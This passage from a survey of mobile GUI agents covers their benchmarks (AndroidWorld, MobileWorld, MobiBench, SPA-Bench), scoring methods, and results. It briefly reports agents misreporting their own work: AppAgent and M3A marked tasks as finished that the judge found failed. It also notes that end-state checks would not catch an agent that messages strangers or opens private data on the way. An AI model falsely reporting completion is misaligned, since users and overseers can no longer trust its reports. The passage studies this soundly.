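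Minitap is also slower, taking 281 seconds for a typical task compared with 137 for the single agent. In the team's ablation tests, which removed one part at a time, removing the division of labour made a large difference, but removing any single check made no measurable difference.

### Calling the large model less often

In *ScopeAct*, Zhang (2026) classified 14,823 actions that seven agents took on AndroidWorld. A program could have listed 82.6% of them in advance from the accessibility tree and the phone's standard commands. Another 11.1% involved text, and 6.3% were taps or drags where the tree has no element, as on a map or a drawing. Choosing from a list is easier than composing an action, so a small, cheap model might be able to choose most of the actions.

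ScopeAct uses a large model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, to divide the request into subgoals. Each subgoal has a stopping condition, such as the saved expense appearing on the screen, and any text the agent will need, such as "Amount: 12.50". At every step, a program called the action builder lists what the agent can do on the current screen. The list includes entering the prepared text in the matching field and any screen positions Sol has supplied.

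A smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, either picks an item from the list or reports that it is stuck or that the subgoal is finished. Sol steps in again if Luna is stuck, the harness detects a lack of progress, or a subgoal takes more than 12 actions. When all the subgoals are finished, Sol checks the result against the original request.

Zhang tested ScopeAct on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, running each three times with different details. ScopeAct called Sol 5.3 times per task, while the six best competing agents, which also used Sol, called it between 18.7 and 85 times. ScopeAct cost about $0.10 and took 98 seconds per task, while the others cost $0.40 to $0.86 and took 175 to 464 seconds. It solved 96.3% of the tasks with a generous limit on actions and 81.0% within AndroidWorld's own limit. The ablations below use the generous limit.

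| Version of ScopeAct | Success rate | Calls to Sol per task |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 96.3% | 5.3 |
| Without automatic interruption | 95.1% | 5.4 |
| Without positions supplied by Sol | 93.4% | 5.3 |
| Without delegation (Sol picks every action) | 79.9% | 20.0 |
| Without prepared text | 77.6% | 8.2 |
| Without the final review | 74.4% | 3.2 |
| Without help when stuck | 60.3% | 2.8 |
| Without the action builder | 58.0% | 8.8 |
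| Without the reasoning model (Luna alone) | 16.7% | 0 |

Success was 79.9% when Sol, the stronger model, picked every action without subgoals or reviews. When Zhang kept the subgoals and reviews and only replaced Luna with Sol as the picker, success was 96.8%. The loss therefore comes from removing the subgoals and reviews, and the choice of picker matters little.

The final review helps because the first plan is often incomplete. Among 254 attempts that reached the end of their plan and didn't involve answering a question, the complete system solved 56 that the version without a review did not, and the version without a review solved 1 that the complete system did not.

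Without the builder, the list contained only a tap, a long press and a swipe for each visible element, which is close to AppAgent's numbered elements without its typing command. The prepared text accounts for much of the difference. When Zhang removed only this text, the agent had to use the on-screen keyboard, and the average number of actions per task rose from 14.3 to 34.7.

The 16.7% figure reflects the combined effect of Luna having no plan, no prepared text and no source of help when it got stuck. Luna spent 3.3 seconds per task choosing actions, compared with 14.5 seconds in the complete system, so most attempts probably ended after a few steps.

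A small model can do well in this role if its choices are narrow enough. ScopeAct still solved 89.9% of tasks when Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, replaced Luna. Minitap's success rate fell to 10% when Favreau and colleagues used a model of similar size as its decision agent. The two tests used different models and tasks, but the roles also differed. Minitap's decision agent has to work out each action itself, without a prepared list, and judge when a subgoal is complete.

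Zhang's results also suggest that planning matters most on hard tasks. ScopeAct succeeded on 97.8% of AndroidWorld's easy tasks and 93.0% of its hard ones, whereas GUI-Owl-7B fell from 73.8% to 14.0% and the 8-billion-parameter MAI-UI from 81.4% to 40.4%. Those two models are far smaller than Sol, so size must explain part of the gap. Zhang studied agents' actions and tested ScopeAct on the same benchmark, AndroidWorld, so ScopeAct may do less well in apps whose accessibility trees leave out more.

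*Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes a simpler way to reduce model calls, by letting the model return several actions in one reply. On desktop computers, more than 40% of the agent's replies contained several actions. The agent doesn't see the screen between those actions, so the method suits predictable sequences such as filling in a form.

### What remains of AppAgent's design

The element list remains most common in systems that use general-purpose models. Minitap still reads the accessibility tree alongside the screenshot, and the model in ScopeAct still answers with an identifier that is valid for only one screen. Models trained for controlling interfaces, such as UI-TARS, mostly use coordinates instead of element numbers, although Qin and colleagues included numbered screenshots in UI-TARS's training data.

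Later agents also keep a text record of past steps, as AppAgent did with its summary, because screenshots take up far more of a model's limited input than text does. UI-TARS sees only the last five screenshots but keeps the text of all its earlier reasoning and actions. In ScopeAct, Sol writes notes to carry information from one app to another.

Later agents have largely dropped AppAgent's practice phase and its notes on individual buttons. Minitap starts each task afresh, and trained models learn about apps in advance. UI-TARS, for example, learned from about six million illustrated software tutorials. Notes may also have become less necessary as models improved, since AppAgent v2 completed all 33 of Mobile-Agent's instructions without them. However, those instructions involved well-known apps such as YouTube and Gmail, and notes could still help in an app the model has never seen.

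Newer agents also ask for help. AppAgent v2 returns control to the user for passwords and payments, and MAI-UI can ask a question when a request is missing information.

Some later agents also use the function calls that AppAgent's developers set out to avoid. MAI-UI can call outside services, such as a map service or the code-hosting site GitHub, and Qwen-UI-Agent can also run text commands on a computer. Zhou and colleagues say such calls help because a single call can replace a long series of taps, each of which might go wrong, and because some jobs are impossible through a phone's apps alone. MAI-UI completed only 51.1% of the MobileWorld tasks that required such tools.

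## Scoring against recorded demonstrations

Most of the scores so far came from agents operating a phone or an emulator, but researchers can also score an agent without running any app. A person does the task while a program saves every screen and action. Later, the harness shows the agent the first saved screen, and the agent proposes an action. The harness compares that action with the person's, shows the next saved screen whether or not they match, and repeats this until the recording ends.

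For the lunch expense, one saved screen might show the empty form, with a tap on the name field as the recorded action. An agent that fills in the amount first is marked wrong, although it would end up with the same expense.

Researchers report step accuracy, which is the share of the agent's actions that match the recording. They also report a stricter score that counts a task as solved only if every action matches.

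### Two large collections

Google researchers made both of the best-known collections. *Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents recordings of people following instructions on emulators. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) introduced AndroidControl, for which 20 people spent a year recording tasks on physical phones.

| | Android in the Wild | AndroidControl |
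|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 715,142 | 15,283 |
| Different instructions | 30,378 | 14,548 |
| Apps | 159, plus at least 198 websites | 833 |
| A tap matches if | it lands within 14% of the screen's size of the recorded tap, or in the same on-screen element, enlarged to 240% | it lands inside the recorded element's rectangle |
| A swipe matches if | it runs along the same axis | it goes in the same direction |

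Android in the Wild is less varied than its size suggests, since 87% of the recordings come from 306 instructions for Google's own apps. Its matching rule is also loose. On a screen 2,400 pixels high, the 14% tolerance is 336 pixels, nearly three times the height of the save button described earlier, so a tap on the neighbouring button could pass. A swipe in the opposite direction to the recorded one also passes.

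AndroidControl's rule is stricter about position and more flexible about equivalent actions. It treats the phone's back command as the same action as a tap on an app's own "Back" button, and an open-app command as the same action as a tap on the app's name.

On AndroidControl, a model trained on the recordings matched 64–71% of individual steps, but it matched every step in only 21.3% of five-step tasks and 7.6% of six-step tasks. Errors compound from step to step, so Li and colleagues at Google calculate that an agent needs about 99% step accuracy to complete 95% of five-step tasks.

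Scoring an agent against recordings requires no phone, log-ins or resetting, and the agent can't accidentally send a message or pay for anything. Two agents tested a year apart get the same screens, so changes in an app's state can't affect the comparison. But the recorded screens go out of date, and a good score on a 2023 version of an app is weak evidence about the current one.

### Correct actions that count as wrong

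Scoring against recorded demonstrations errs mainly by rejecting valid alternatives to the recorded actions. Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) counted the valid actions on 4,173 saved screens from 508 tasks in *MobiBench* and found an average of 2.95 per screen.

Suppose every step has three valid actions and a perfect agent chooses among them at random. It matches the recording one time in three, so its step accuracy is 33%. On a five-step task, it matches every step only once in 243 attempts, which gives it a task score of 0.4%.

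Real agents do better than this because they tend to prefer the same obvious routes as people. Im and colleagues tested a GPT-4.1 agent on 105 AndroidWorld tasks. It scored 34.0% when any valid action counted and 16.2% when only the recorded action did. On a typical eight-step task, choosing a different valid action about 9% of the time would be enough to cause a loss of that size, since 0.91⁸ is about 0.47.

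The error also makes agents look closer in ability. With the best set-up for each model, GPT-4.1 scored 42.7% on the full 508 tasks and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored 32.7%. When only the recorded actions counted as correct, they scored 27.4% and 23.0%, so the gap shrank from 10 points to about 4.

Rankings can change too. AndroidControl originally accepted any tap inside the right element, but some later users compared tap coordinates instead, often requiring an exact match. *AndroidControl-Curated* (Leung, Xi and Zuo, 2025) rescored five models on the harder tasks, first with the element rule and then with corrected instructions and answers. The scores appear to be the share of steps done correctly, because they are too high to be the share of whole tasks completed.

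| Model | Coordinates must match | Tap inside the element | Plus corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 61.2% | 71.7% | 76.5% |
| Infi-GUI-R1 | 59.0% | 67.6% | 70.7% |
| Magma-R1 (their own model) | 57.6% | 69.1% | 75.3% |
| GUI-R1-7B | 46.3% | 53.2% | 57.5% |
| GUI-R1-3B | 41.5% | 49.4% | 54.4% |

The element rule alone added 7 to 11.5 points and moved Magma-R1 ahead of Infi-GUI-R1. The corrections added another 3 to 6 points. In one corrected task, the agent had to find a recipe for venison goulash, and a tap on the search bar counted as wrong because the recorded action was to type the search text. In another, the recorded action was a swipe that did not help reach the goal.

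The gain from the corrections is probably overstated, because Leung and colleagues looked for faulty tasks only among those that all three of their reference models had failed. Correcting such a task can raise those models' scores but never lower them, and any faulty answer that let a wrong action pass stayed in the test. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the share of faulty items, about 30% in one place and over 70% in another.

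Matching also favours agents trained on similar recordings. If the people who made AndroidControl usually tapped the search icon before typing, a model trained on their recordings learns to do the same and gets credit for it on the test recordings. The best model trained on AndroidControl reached 71.5% step accuracy on test recordings similar to its training data, while the best model not trained on it reached 42.1%. The gap probably reflects both skill and shared habits, but we can't tell from the recordings how much each contributes.

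### Why recordings can't test recovery

An agent that opens the wrong menu on a real phone sees that menu next, and can either notice the mistake and go back or get lost. In a recorded test, the next screen is the one the human demonstrator reached, so the agent neither recovers nor gets lost.

The two kinds of score err in opposite directions when an agent makes a mistake. If every action must match the recording, one mistake fails the task, even if the agent would have corrected it at the next step. Step accuracy is too high for an agent that would have got lost, because the harness puts it back on the right screen after each mistake. In AndroidControl, the harness also gives the agent a history of the demonstrator's actions instead of its own.

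Rawles and colleagues checked Android in the Wild's strict score by having people judge an agent's live attempts, about 87 for each of four test sets. The success rates based on their judgments were typically higher than the automatic ones, partly because the matching rule treated the phone's back button and the app's own back button as different actions. But the judges also failed any attempt that included a wrong action, so this check doesn't measure whether an agent can recover from a mistake.

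### MobiBench: several right answers per screen

Im and colleagues keep one recording per task but store every valid action for each screen. They took the recordings from four existing collections. Two language models proposed possible actions for each screen, and 27 annotators without special training added missing ones and removed wrong ones. Three annotators then checked each screen, and the majority decided.

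If the agent's action is on the list of accepted actions, the harness moves to the next screen in the original recording and rewrites the history as if the agent had taken the recorded action. For the lunch expense, the agent might enter the amount first. This now counts as right, but the next screen shows the name filled in and the amount empty, and the history records that the agent entered the name, so the agent enters the amount again.

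With this shortcut, annotators needed 991 screens for the AndroidWorld tasks. Im and colleagues estimate that recording every valid route would take about 6,533.

The MobiBench paper reports 94.72% agreement with human evaluators, but this figure compares two average success rates, not the results on individual tasks. Three people judged the GPT-4.1 agent's live attempts at the 105 AndroidWorld tasks and put its success rate at 32.27%, while MobiBench put it at 33.97%. The difference is 5.3% of the human figure, which leaves 94.7%. In principle, two tests with these averages could agree on as few as a third of the tasks, if the agent succeeded on entirely different ones in each.

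The breakdown by the number of elements on the screen suggests that errors did cancel out:

| Screens | Tasks | People judging live attempts | MobiBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (up to 25 elements) | 43 | 46.5% | 41.9% |
| Moderate (26–40) | 46 | 24.4% | 21.7% |
| Complex (over 40) | 16 | 17.4% | 47.9% |

MobiBench undercounted the agent's successes by about three on the first two groups and overcounted them by five on the third. Im and colleagues attribute the overcount to the annotators' preference for short routes. When an agent chooses a valid but longer route, MobiBench returns it to the short one at the next step, so the agent avoids the extra steps where it might have failed.

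The comparison with people also covers only one agent. The averages could be close for that agent and further apart for another, and MobiBench could then rank the two wrongly. There is some reason for concern because GUI-Owl-7B, the small trained model from the previous section, solved none of MobiBench's 508 tasks, although Favreau and colleagues list it at 66.4% on AndroidWorld. Its score rose to 36.2% when Im and colleagues ignored the actions of opening the app and declaring the task finished. They blame its training data, in which each of these actions appears only once per task. The scoring may also be partly responsible, because an agent that checks its work once more before finishing can fail a recorded test but loses almost nothing on an emulator.

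MobiBench still can't test recovery, because one invalid action fails the task. It also leaves out pop-ups, advertisements and crashes, and has few tasks that span several apps.

### Saved screens that the agent can move through

Other researchers join many recordings into a map of saved screens, with actions leading from one screen to another. The agent can then move between screens as it would on a phone, and its mistakes affect which screens it sees next, but the map stays the same between runs.

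Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SMAN-Bench*, built 12,856 tasks on such a map of 49 apps, which a program had explored automatically. They score agents both against a single recording and by free movement on the map, where an agent succeeds if it reaches a suitable final page within a step budget of 20 or 25. These are their success rates on simple tasks for AppAgent and Mobile-Agent-v2, a successor to Mobile-Agent that reviews the results of its own actions:

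| Model | AppAgent, single recording | AppAgent, map | Mobile-Agent-v2, single recording | Mobile-Agent-v2, map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.5% | 19.8% | 13.5% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4V | 6.0% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 21.1% | 20.6% | 13.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 20.5% | 12.6% | 3.0% | 4.5% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that AppAgent does best against single recordings and Mobile-Agent-v2 does best on the map, because reviewing its actions helps Mobile-Agent-v2 recover from mistakes. The order reverses with the two GPT models, but AppAgent leads on both tests with the two Qwen models. A single recording can also overstate an agent's ability. AppAgent with Qwen-VL-Max scored 8 points lower on the map, where its mistakes carried forward, even though the map accepts more routes.

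A map of an app includes only what someone has saved. In SMAN-Bench, a search counts as invalid if its wording isn't in a fixed list, so an agent can fail with a sensible query.

Each of the 175 tasks in *ColorBench* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has at least two correct routes and several typical wrong ones, from which the agent can return. The success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-32B rose from 17.1% to 25.1% when the researchers added a component that reviews past actions. Scoring against a single recording could hardly reveal such a gain, because the agent would fail the task at its first wrong step.

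Some of ColorBench's wrong turns come from mistakes that models made, so the map is realistic for those models, but a newer agent may make mistakes that the map doesn't include. Across all the models tested, agents tried an average of only 1.9 different actions per screen, not counting general commands such as "back", which suggests that a map of manageable size can cover most of what they do. But Song and colleagues measured this on ColorBench itself, and they compared the map with real phones only through selected examples, without an overall agreement figure.

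*ElderBench* (2026), a test of agents for older adults, still uses recordings because log-ins and changing content made tests on live apps hard to repeat. It merges several people's recordings of each task into a map. The benchmark accepts taps up to 50 pixels off target and approximate text, but the agent must reach the final screen and declare that it has finished.

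## Emulator tests with programmed checks

An agent tested on an emulator can recover from its mistakes, unlike one tested against a single recording. When the agent stops, a program can check the apps' stored data to determine whether the agent fulfilled the request, whatever steps it took.

The best-known test of this kind is AndroidWorld, which Rawles and colleagues at Google released in 2024. It has 116 task templates in 20 apps. A template is an instruction with blanks, such as "Send a text message using Simple SMS Messenger to {number} with message: {message}". The program fills in the blanks based on a seed, the number that starts a random generator, so teams that use the same seed get the same phone numbers, dates and file names. A new seed produces new ones.

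Some blanks change the task itself as well as its details. In one note-editing template, the seed determines whether the agent must add text at the top of a note, add it at the bottom, or replace all of its text. Replacing takes more steps because the agent has to select and delete the old text first.

The apps come from F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source apps, and from Android itself, such as Settings and Contacts. Rawles and colleagues chose apps that need no log-in and keep their data on the phone. A calendar app, the Settings app, the note-taking app Markor and a recipe app account for about half the tasks.

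The harness also always emulates a Pixel 6 running Android 13 with the same app versions. Before each task it sets the clock to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023, so "tomorrow" is always a Monday.

### One task from set-up to verdict

Each template has its own code to set up the phone, check whether the attempt succeeded, and remove what the attempt left behind.

Suppose the seed fills the text-message template with the number 555 0142 and the message "Dinner is at 7". The set-up empties `mmssms.db`, the database where Android stores text messages. The agent then receives the instruction and has up to 12 steps to open the messaging app, start a conversation, enter the number and the text, and tap send.

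When the agent stops, the checker reads the messages in the database through adb and looks for one with the right number and the right text. These are some possible outcomes:

| What the agent did | Number in the database | Text in the database | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent the message correctly | 555 0142 | Dinner is at 7 | Success |
| Mistyped the number | 555 0124 | Dinner is at 7 | Failure |
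| Typed everything but never tapped send | No sent message | No sent message | Failure |

The clean-up then empties the database again. The code that Rawles and colleagues print checks only whether a matching message exists, so the agent's earlier mistakes don't affect the result. An agent that texted a stranger before the right person would pass.

Other checkers look for a row in Pro Expense's database, check for a file with a certain name and content, or query Android to see whether Wi-Fi is on.

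A deletion task needs more preparation, because an empty phone would make it trivial. If the agent has to delete Friday's events, the set-up adds them to the calendar's database, along with events on other days that the agent should leave alone.

About a fifth of the tasks ask a question, such as which events the user has on a given date. To ensure that only one answer is right, the set-up creates the events that form the answer and adds random events only on other dates. The checker works out the answer from the events created during set-up and compares it as text with the agent's reply, so the instruction has to specify the format, for example a comma-separated list of titles.

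A few templates combine two tasks, each worth half the score. In one, the agent must create a note and then send its content as a text message.

### Why the designers read stored data

A checker could instead search the final screen for "Lunch" and "$12.50". Rawles and colleagues prefer stored data because a checker that uses the same storage as the app is fast and accurate, and a change in the app's appearance doesn't affect it. The code is also reusable, since the same test for a file's existence works for a note-taking app, a file manager and a music player. A program that can read a database can also write to it, which helps with set-up.

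The method doesn't require the app's source code either. AndroidEnv, an earlier Google system that AndroidWorld builds on, relied on code added to each app to report success.

The argument is convincing for apps whose versions never change. But an update that renames a database column could break a checker that reads it as easily as a redesign breaks one that searches the screen. AndroidWorld avoids this by freezing the app versions, so its tasks become more outdated each year.

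Some tasks leave nothing in storage to check. In one template, the agent must fill in a new contact without saving it, and in another, it must set a timer without starting it. For seven templates, including these two, the checker reads the elements on the screen instead.

### The first results

Rawles and colleagues built an agent, M3A, to try out the test. Like AppAgent, it chooses an action from a list of on-screen elements, compares the screen before and after, and writes a summary for the next step, but it has no practice phase. With GPT-4 Turbo and only the accessibility tree, it scored 30.6%, the best result of the agents they tested. It scored 25.4% when it also received screenshots with numbered elements. SeeAct, a website agent that the team adapted to Android, scored 15.5%.

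These scores came from a single seed. When the team ran the text-only version of M3A with three seeds, it scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%. That seven-point spread is wider than the gap between M3A with and without screenshots, so the single-seed scores don't show which version was better.

The lunch expense shows why the seed matters. If the seed produced the category "Housing" or "Social", M3A could finish the task, because both were in view. If it produced "Food", M3A consistently failed, because it never discovered that the row of categories scrolls sideways. A test with one fixed expense would have made M3A look either able or unable to do the task, depending on the category. Changing the phone mattered less, as M3A scored 28.4% on a Pixel 5 with Android 12, about the same as its three-seed average of 29.0%.

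### The human score

The human score of 80.0% comes from two software engineers who did the tasks on the emulator, with the same kind of instruction as the agent and one attempt at each task. The score may seem low for tasks such as turning off Bluetooth or saving a note.

Most of the engineers' failures came from misreading the instruction or from small slips, such as giving a file the wrong extension. The checker fails a note saved as `.md` when the instruction specified `.txt`, although many users wouldn't mind. The other failures came from unfamiliar apps whose interfaces the engineers couldn't work out on the first attempt.

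The human score therefore measures how often a newcomer gets every detail right the first time. People who used these apps daily, or who could try again, would probably do better. The score also comes from only two engineers, too few to show much about how people differ. If both attempted all 116 tasks, the confidence interval from chance alone would be roughly 74–85%.

Agents can avoid this kind of error more easily because a language model can copy a file name like `ipsum_mNcKd36pDq.txt` exactly from its instructions, while a person has to type it by hand. Published agent scores now reach 97.4%, far above the human score, but *AndroidFlux* (2026) lists only 71.6% for the agent with that score in a new run.

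### Small web tasks: MobileMiniWoB++

AndroidWorld also includes a simpler set of tasks adapted from an older collection, MiniWoB++. Each task is a small artificial web page where the agent has to do something like pick a date or highlight some text. Rawles and colleagues display 92 of these pages inside an Android app and replace some parts with Android's own controls, such as its date picker. They left out tasks that don't work on an emulated touchscreen, including one that requires chasing a moving circle.

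People solved all of these web tasks. The best agents solved 67.7% of the 62 they attempted. With GPT-4 Turbo, numbered screenshots raised M3A's score from 59.7% to 67.7%, although they had lowered it on the main tasks. The team suggests that screenshots help more on web pages because the accessibility trees of web pages are often incomplete. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, however, screenshots lowered the score from 57.4% to 40.3% on the web tasks and raised it slightly on the main tasks, so the effect may depend more on the model than on the trees.

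### MobileWorld, a harder successor

By late 2025, the leading agents had passed 90% on AndroidWorld, which made it hard to distinguish them by score. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba responded with *MobileWorld*, which has 201 tasks in 20 apps. In MobileWorld, 62.2% of tasks involve more than one app, compared with 9.5% in AndroidWorld. An agent using GPT-5 averaged 27.8 steps on MobileWorld tasks and 14.3 on AndroidWorld tasks.

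MobileWorld also includes workplace chat, social media and shopping apps, which AndroidWorld had to leave out because they keep their data on a company's servers, where a checker can't read it. Kong and colleagues use open-source equivalents and run the servers themselves, so the checker can query the server's database directly. Mattermost replaces Slack, Mastodon replaces X, and a modified open-source shop replaces a commercial one.

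| How the checker decides | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Queries a database on the app's server | 95 | Reply to a Mastodon post about moussaka with a given sentence |
| Inspects files and databases on the phone | 74 | Set a weekend alarm for 8:25 with a certain ringtone and no vibration |
| Compares the agent's answer with a stored one | 22 | Report the driving distance to Tianjin in kilometres |
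| Reads a record that the app writes during the attempt | 10 | Remove electronic products from a shopping cart |

Before accepting a task, annotators completed it themselves and ran the checker on the result. If the checker still reported failure after five attempts, the task went back to its designers. This procedure catches checkers that reject correct work but is much less likely to catch those that accept incorrect work, because the annotators were all trying to succeed.

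#### Asking the user

In 45 of the tasks, the instruction lacks something the agent needs. An annotator writes a complete request, such as sending an email to a particular address, then replaces the address with the name "Kevin" and checks that the address isn't anywhere on the phone. The agent should notice the gap and ask. GPT-4.1 plays the user, with access to the missing information and instructions to refuse any unrelated question.

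Kong and colleagues score the questions as well as the outcome. A solved task earns 1 divided by the number of questions the agent asked, so one question earns 1 point and two earn half a point. A failed task, or one that the agent solved without asking, earns nothing. The quality score is

total points / (*N* + *T*)

where *N* is the number of tasks that require a question and *T* is the number of other tasks in which the agent asked one anyway. For example, an agent that solves 28 of the 45 tasks with one question each, and asks needless questions in 10 other tasks, scores 28/55, or 0.51. GPT-5 solved 62.2% of these tasks, which is 28 of 45, but its quality score was 0.40, so it must have asked more than it needed to.

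The checker gives the same verdict for the same final state, but the simulated user adds some randomness because GPT-4.1 can word its answers differently between runs, and the agent may react differently.

Another 40 tasks require outside tools, which the agent calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to other services. In one, the agent fetches a software project's description from GitHub and sends a summary to colleagues in Mattermost. These tasks depend partly on live services, which the self-hosted servers were meant to avoid, so a project's description or a stock price can change after the annotators have written the checker.

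#### Scores then and now

The best agent at publication solved 51.7% of all 201 tasks. It used GPT-5 to choose actions and a small model to find the right point on the screen. GPT-5 scored 54.0% on ordinary tasks, 62.2% on tasks that required asking a question and 51.6% on tasks with outside tools. Weighted by the number of tasks, these scores average 55%, so the published figures are slightly inconsistent. The best single model, without such a framework, scored 20.9%.

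*Trace2World* (2026) lists *Qwen-UI-Agent*'s score of 82.1% under the 117 tasks that need neither questions nor outside tools. When the test was published, it had 116 such tasks and the best score on them was 55.6%, by the version that used Gemini 3 Pro. The gain over seven months is therefore about 26 points, which is large but less than the 30 it appears to be. Qwen-UI-Agent's score was the highest in the October 2026 list, ahead of UI-Venus-2-27B with 76.1% and Kimi-K3 with 74.4%. Alibaba built both the test and Qwen-UI-Agent.

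Some models with similar scores on AndroidWorld have very different scores on MobileWorld. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) lists GUI-Owl-1.5-32B at 69.8% on AndroidWorld and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-235B at 63.7%. On MobileWorld, they score 43.9% and 12.8%, so the gap grows from 6 points to 31.

Kong and colleagues describe failures with several causes. In one long task, an agent had to add a numbered prefix to the name of every file in a folder, but it forgot which files it had done and renamed them again. Another agent added up the three most expensive items in a shopping cart incorrectly. One that had to look up the driving distance from the user's hometown assumed the hometown was Shanghai instead of asking. Another couldn't find the figures it needed in a very long document that an outside tool returned, and most agents that had to schedule a lunch for "tomorrow" didn't check the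 date on the phone. AndroidWorld's tasks are shorter and mostly within a single app, so agents have fewer chances to make such mistakes.

### AndroidLab and iOSWorld

*AndroidLab* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has 138 tasks in nine apps that work offline. It divides most tasks into sub-goals, each tied to particular elements in the accessibility tree, and the harness checks for these elements throughout the attempt. An agent that sets an alarm, for instance, passes if the right time and repeat days appear on the screen at some point. This method can score tasks that leave no convenient trace in storage, but it depends on the look of the app, which Rawles and colleagues wanted to avoid. For the 45 tasks that ask a question, a language model compares the answer with the correct one. The best agent tested solved 31.2% of the 138 tasks. In *MobileWeave* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL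 solved 43% over two runs, and a version with further training solved 63%.

For the iPhone, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) built *iOSWorld*, which runs on Apple's iPhone simulator and therefore needs a Mac. It has 133 tasks in 26 apps that the team wrote for it. All the apps hold data about one fictional person, Jordan Avery, so a food order in one app appears as a bank charge in another and a receipt in a third. Some tasks rely on this shared data. For example, the agent must book a ride along Jordan's usual route without being told the route.

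The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, solved 52% of the tasks when it had both the screenshot and the list of on-screen elements, and 26% with the screenshot alone. An agent on an ordinary iPhone wouldn't have that list. Jang and colleagues use a model as the judge instead of a programmed checker, and the model agreed with people on 89% of 128 attempts. *iPrefBench* (2026) reuses Jordan Avery's data and adds a simulated user whom the agent can consult.

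### What a programmed check can't reach

If a checker has no defects and finds the right row in the database, the agent really has produced that result. A convincing final screen might mislead a judge, but it doesn't affect this check. However, most checkers examine only the end state. The database entry for the lunch expense is the same whether the agent went straight to the form or opened the user's private messages on the way.

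The method also works only where researchers control the data, and the self-hosted substitutes that allow this differ from the apps they replace. Mattermost does much of what Slack does, but its buttons are in different places, so an agent gets no benefit from having learned Slack's layout. AndroidWorld avoids the log-in codes and security checks that come with real accounts by choosing apps that need no account.

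Payments are also hard to test, because a test in a real shopping app must either spend money or stop before the last step, where a mistake costs the most. MobileWorld's shop can process an order without charging anyone, but a test there can't show how an agent handles a bank's confirmation screen.

Changing content can make a programmed check unreliable even when the app can be inspected. The cheapest flight on Friday, for example, may change within an hour, and a checker with an old stored answer would reject a correct answer. Designers can freeze the content, as AndroidWorld does, but then the agent never encounters the new offers, rearranged pages and advertisements common in commercial apps.

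These omissions don't necessarily make the tests easier than real use. Rawles and colleagues found that open-source apps are often harder for agents because commercial apps tend to offer more shortcuts. In one failed attempt, an agent asked to delete every note in Markor kept searching for a "delete all" button that the app doesn't have.

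## Commercial apps scored by people or by models

AndroidWorld leaves out WhatsApp, Amazon, Spotify and most other everyday apps because an automated checker can't read their data. A researcher who asks an agent to put a book in an Amazon cart can see the cart on the screen but can't query the database behind it.

Agents may be unable to read a commercial app's accessibility tree. *AndroidLens* (2025), a benchmark with many commercial apps, covers only agents that work from screenshots, because many of these apps block access to their layouts.

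The judge therefore has only the screenshots and the list of the agent's actions to decide whether an attempt succeeded. In the early studies, the judges were people. *SPA-BENCH* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) lists AppAgent's 2023 test among those that people scored, a detail that the Tencent team left out. But Chen and colleagues ran about 3,700 attempts for their own benchmark, and a person spending three minutes on each would need 185 hours. They and several later teams used a vision-language model as the judge instead, and compared its verdicts with people's.

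### SPA-Bench: a word search, then a model

SPA-Bench has 340 tasks in 68 apps, half in English and half in Chinese. Of the tasks, 300 stay within one app and 40 involve two or three. Chen and colleagues ran most English tasks on emulators, but most Chinese tasks needed physical phones because the apps restrict log-ins or don't work on an emulator.

For each single-app task, annotators listed a few words that must appear on the final screen of a successful attempt, such as "notification" and "history" for the task of turning on the phone's notification history. A program reads the text in the agent's screenshots, starting from the last, and fails the attempt if no screenshot contains all the words. Otherwise, GPT-4o judges whether the attempt succeeded, based on the task, the screenshots and the actions.

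The word search eliminated the need for GPT-4o to judge 31% of the English attempts and 67% of the Chinese ones. It also made the verdicts more accurate, especially in Chinese, where GPT-4o's judgments were less reliable.

GPT-4o's instructions settle some debatable cases in advance. If the task asks for a filter, for instance, the agent must use the app's own filter. Adding the condition to the search words counts as a failure, though a user who got the right results that way might disagree.

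For tasks that span several apps, a model splits the request into one part per app, and people review the split. Another model call divides the screenshots by app. The judge then checks the parts in order and stops at the first failure.

Chen and colleagues measured agreement with people by F1, which combines two kinds of error. If *TP* is the number of successes that the judge passes, *FP* the number of failures that it passes and *FN* the number of successes that it rejects, then

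F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

F1 doesn't count correctly rejected failures, so a judge can't earn a high score by marking every attempt as failed. On single-app tasks, F1 was 0.926 in English and 0.884 in Chinese. On tasks with several apps, it was 0.833 in English and 0.857 in Chinese.

The figures for several apps depend on a few successes. In the English comparison, four agents each attempted 20 tasks, and according to the published scores the pipeline passed six of those 80 attempts. If people checked the same attempts, an F1 of 0.833 must come from five correct passes, one wrong pass and one wrong rejection. One more wrong rejection would have lowered the F1 to 0.77.

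The table gives the success rates of five agents that used GPT-4o and the best result among four smaller models trained to operate phones. T3A is the version of M3A that reads only the accessibility tree.

| Agent | One app, English | One app, Chinese | Several apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3A | 64.0% | 44.7% | 15.0% |
| T3A | 48.7% | 38.0% | 10.0% |
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 43.3% | 44.0% | 10.0% |
| Mobile-Agent | 38.7% | 24.0% | 7.5% |
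| AppAgent | 34.0% | 24.7% | 0% |
| Best of four trained models | 5.3% | 2.7% | 0% |

AppAgent had no notes in this test because Chen and colleagues didn't allow exploration beforehand, so its score is most fairly compared with the 48.9% it got without notes on its developers' own tasks. The trained models had done well in earlier tests against recorded demonstrations, which supports the doubts about such tests raised in the section on recordings.

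The pipeline also shows that an agent's own report of finishing a task is unreliable. AppAgent marked 49 of the 150 English tasks as finished, but the pipeline judged 17 of those to be failures. M3A marked 127 as finished, and the pipeline judged 31 of those to be failures.

### A3: checking the states along the way

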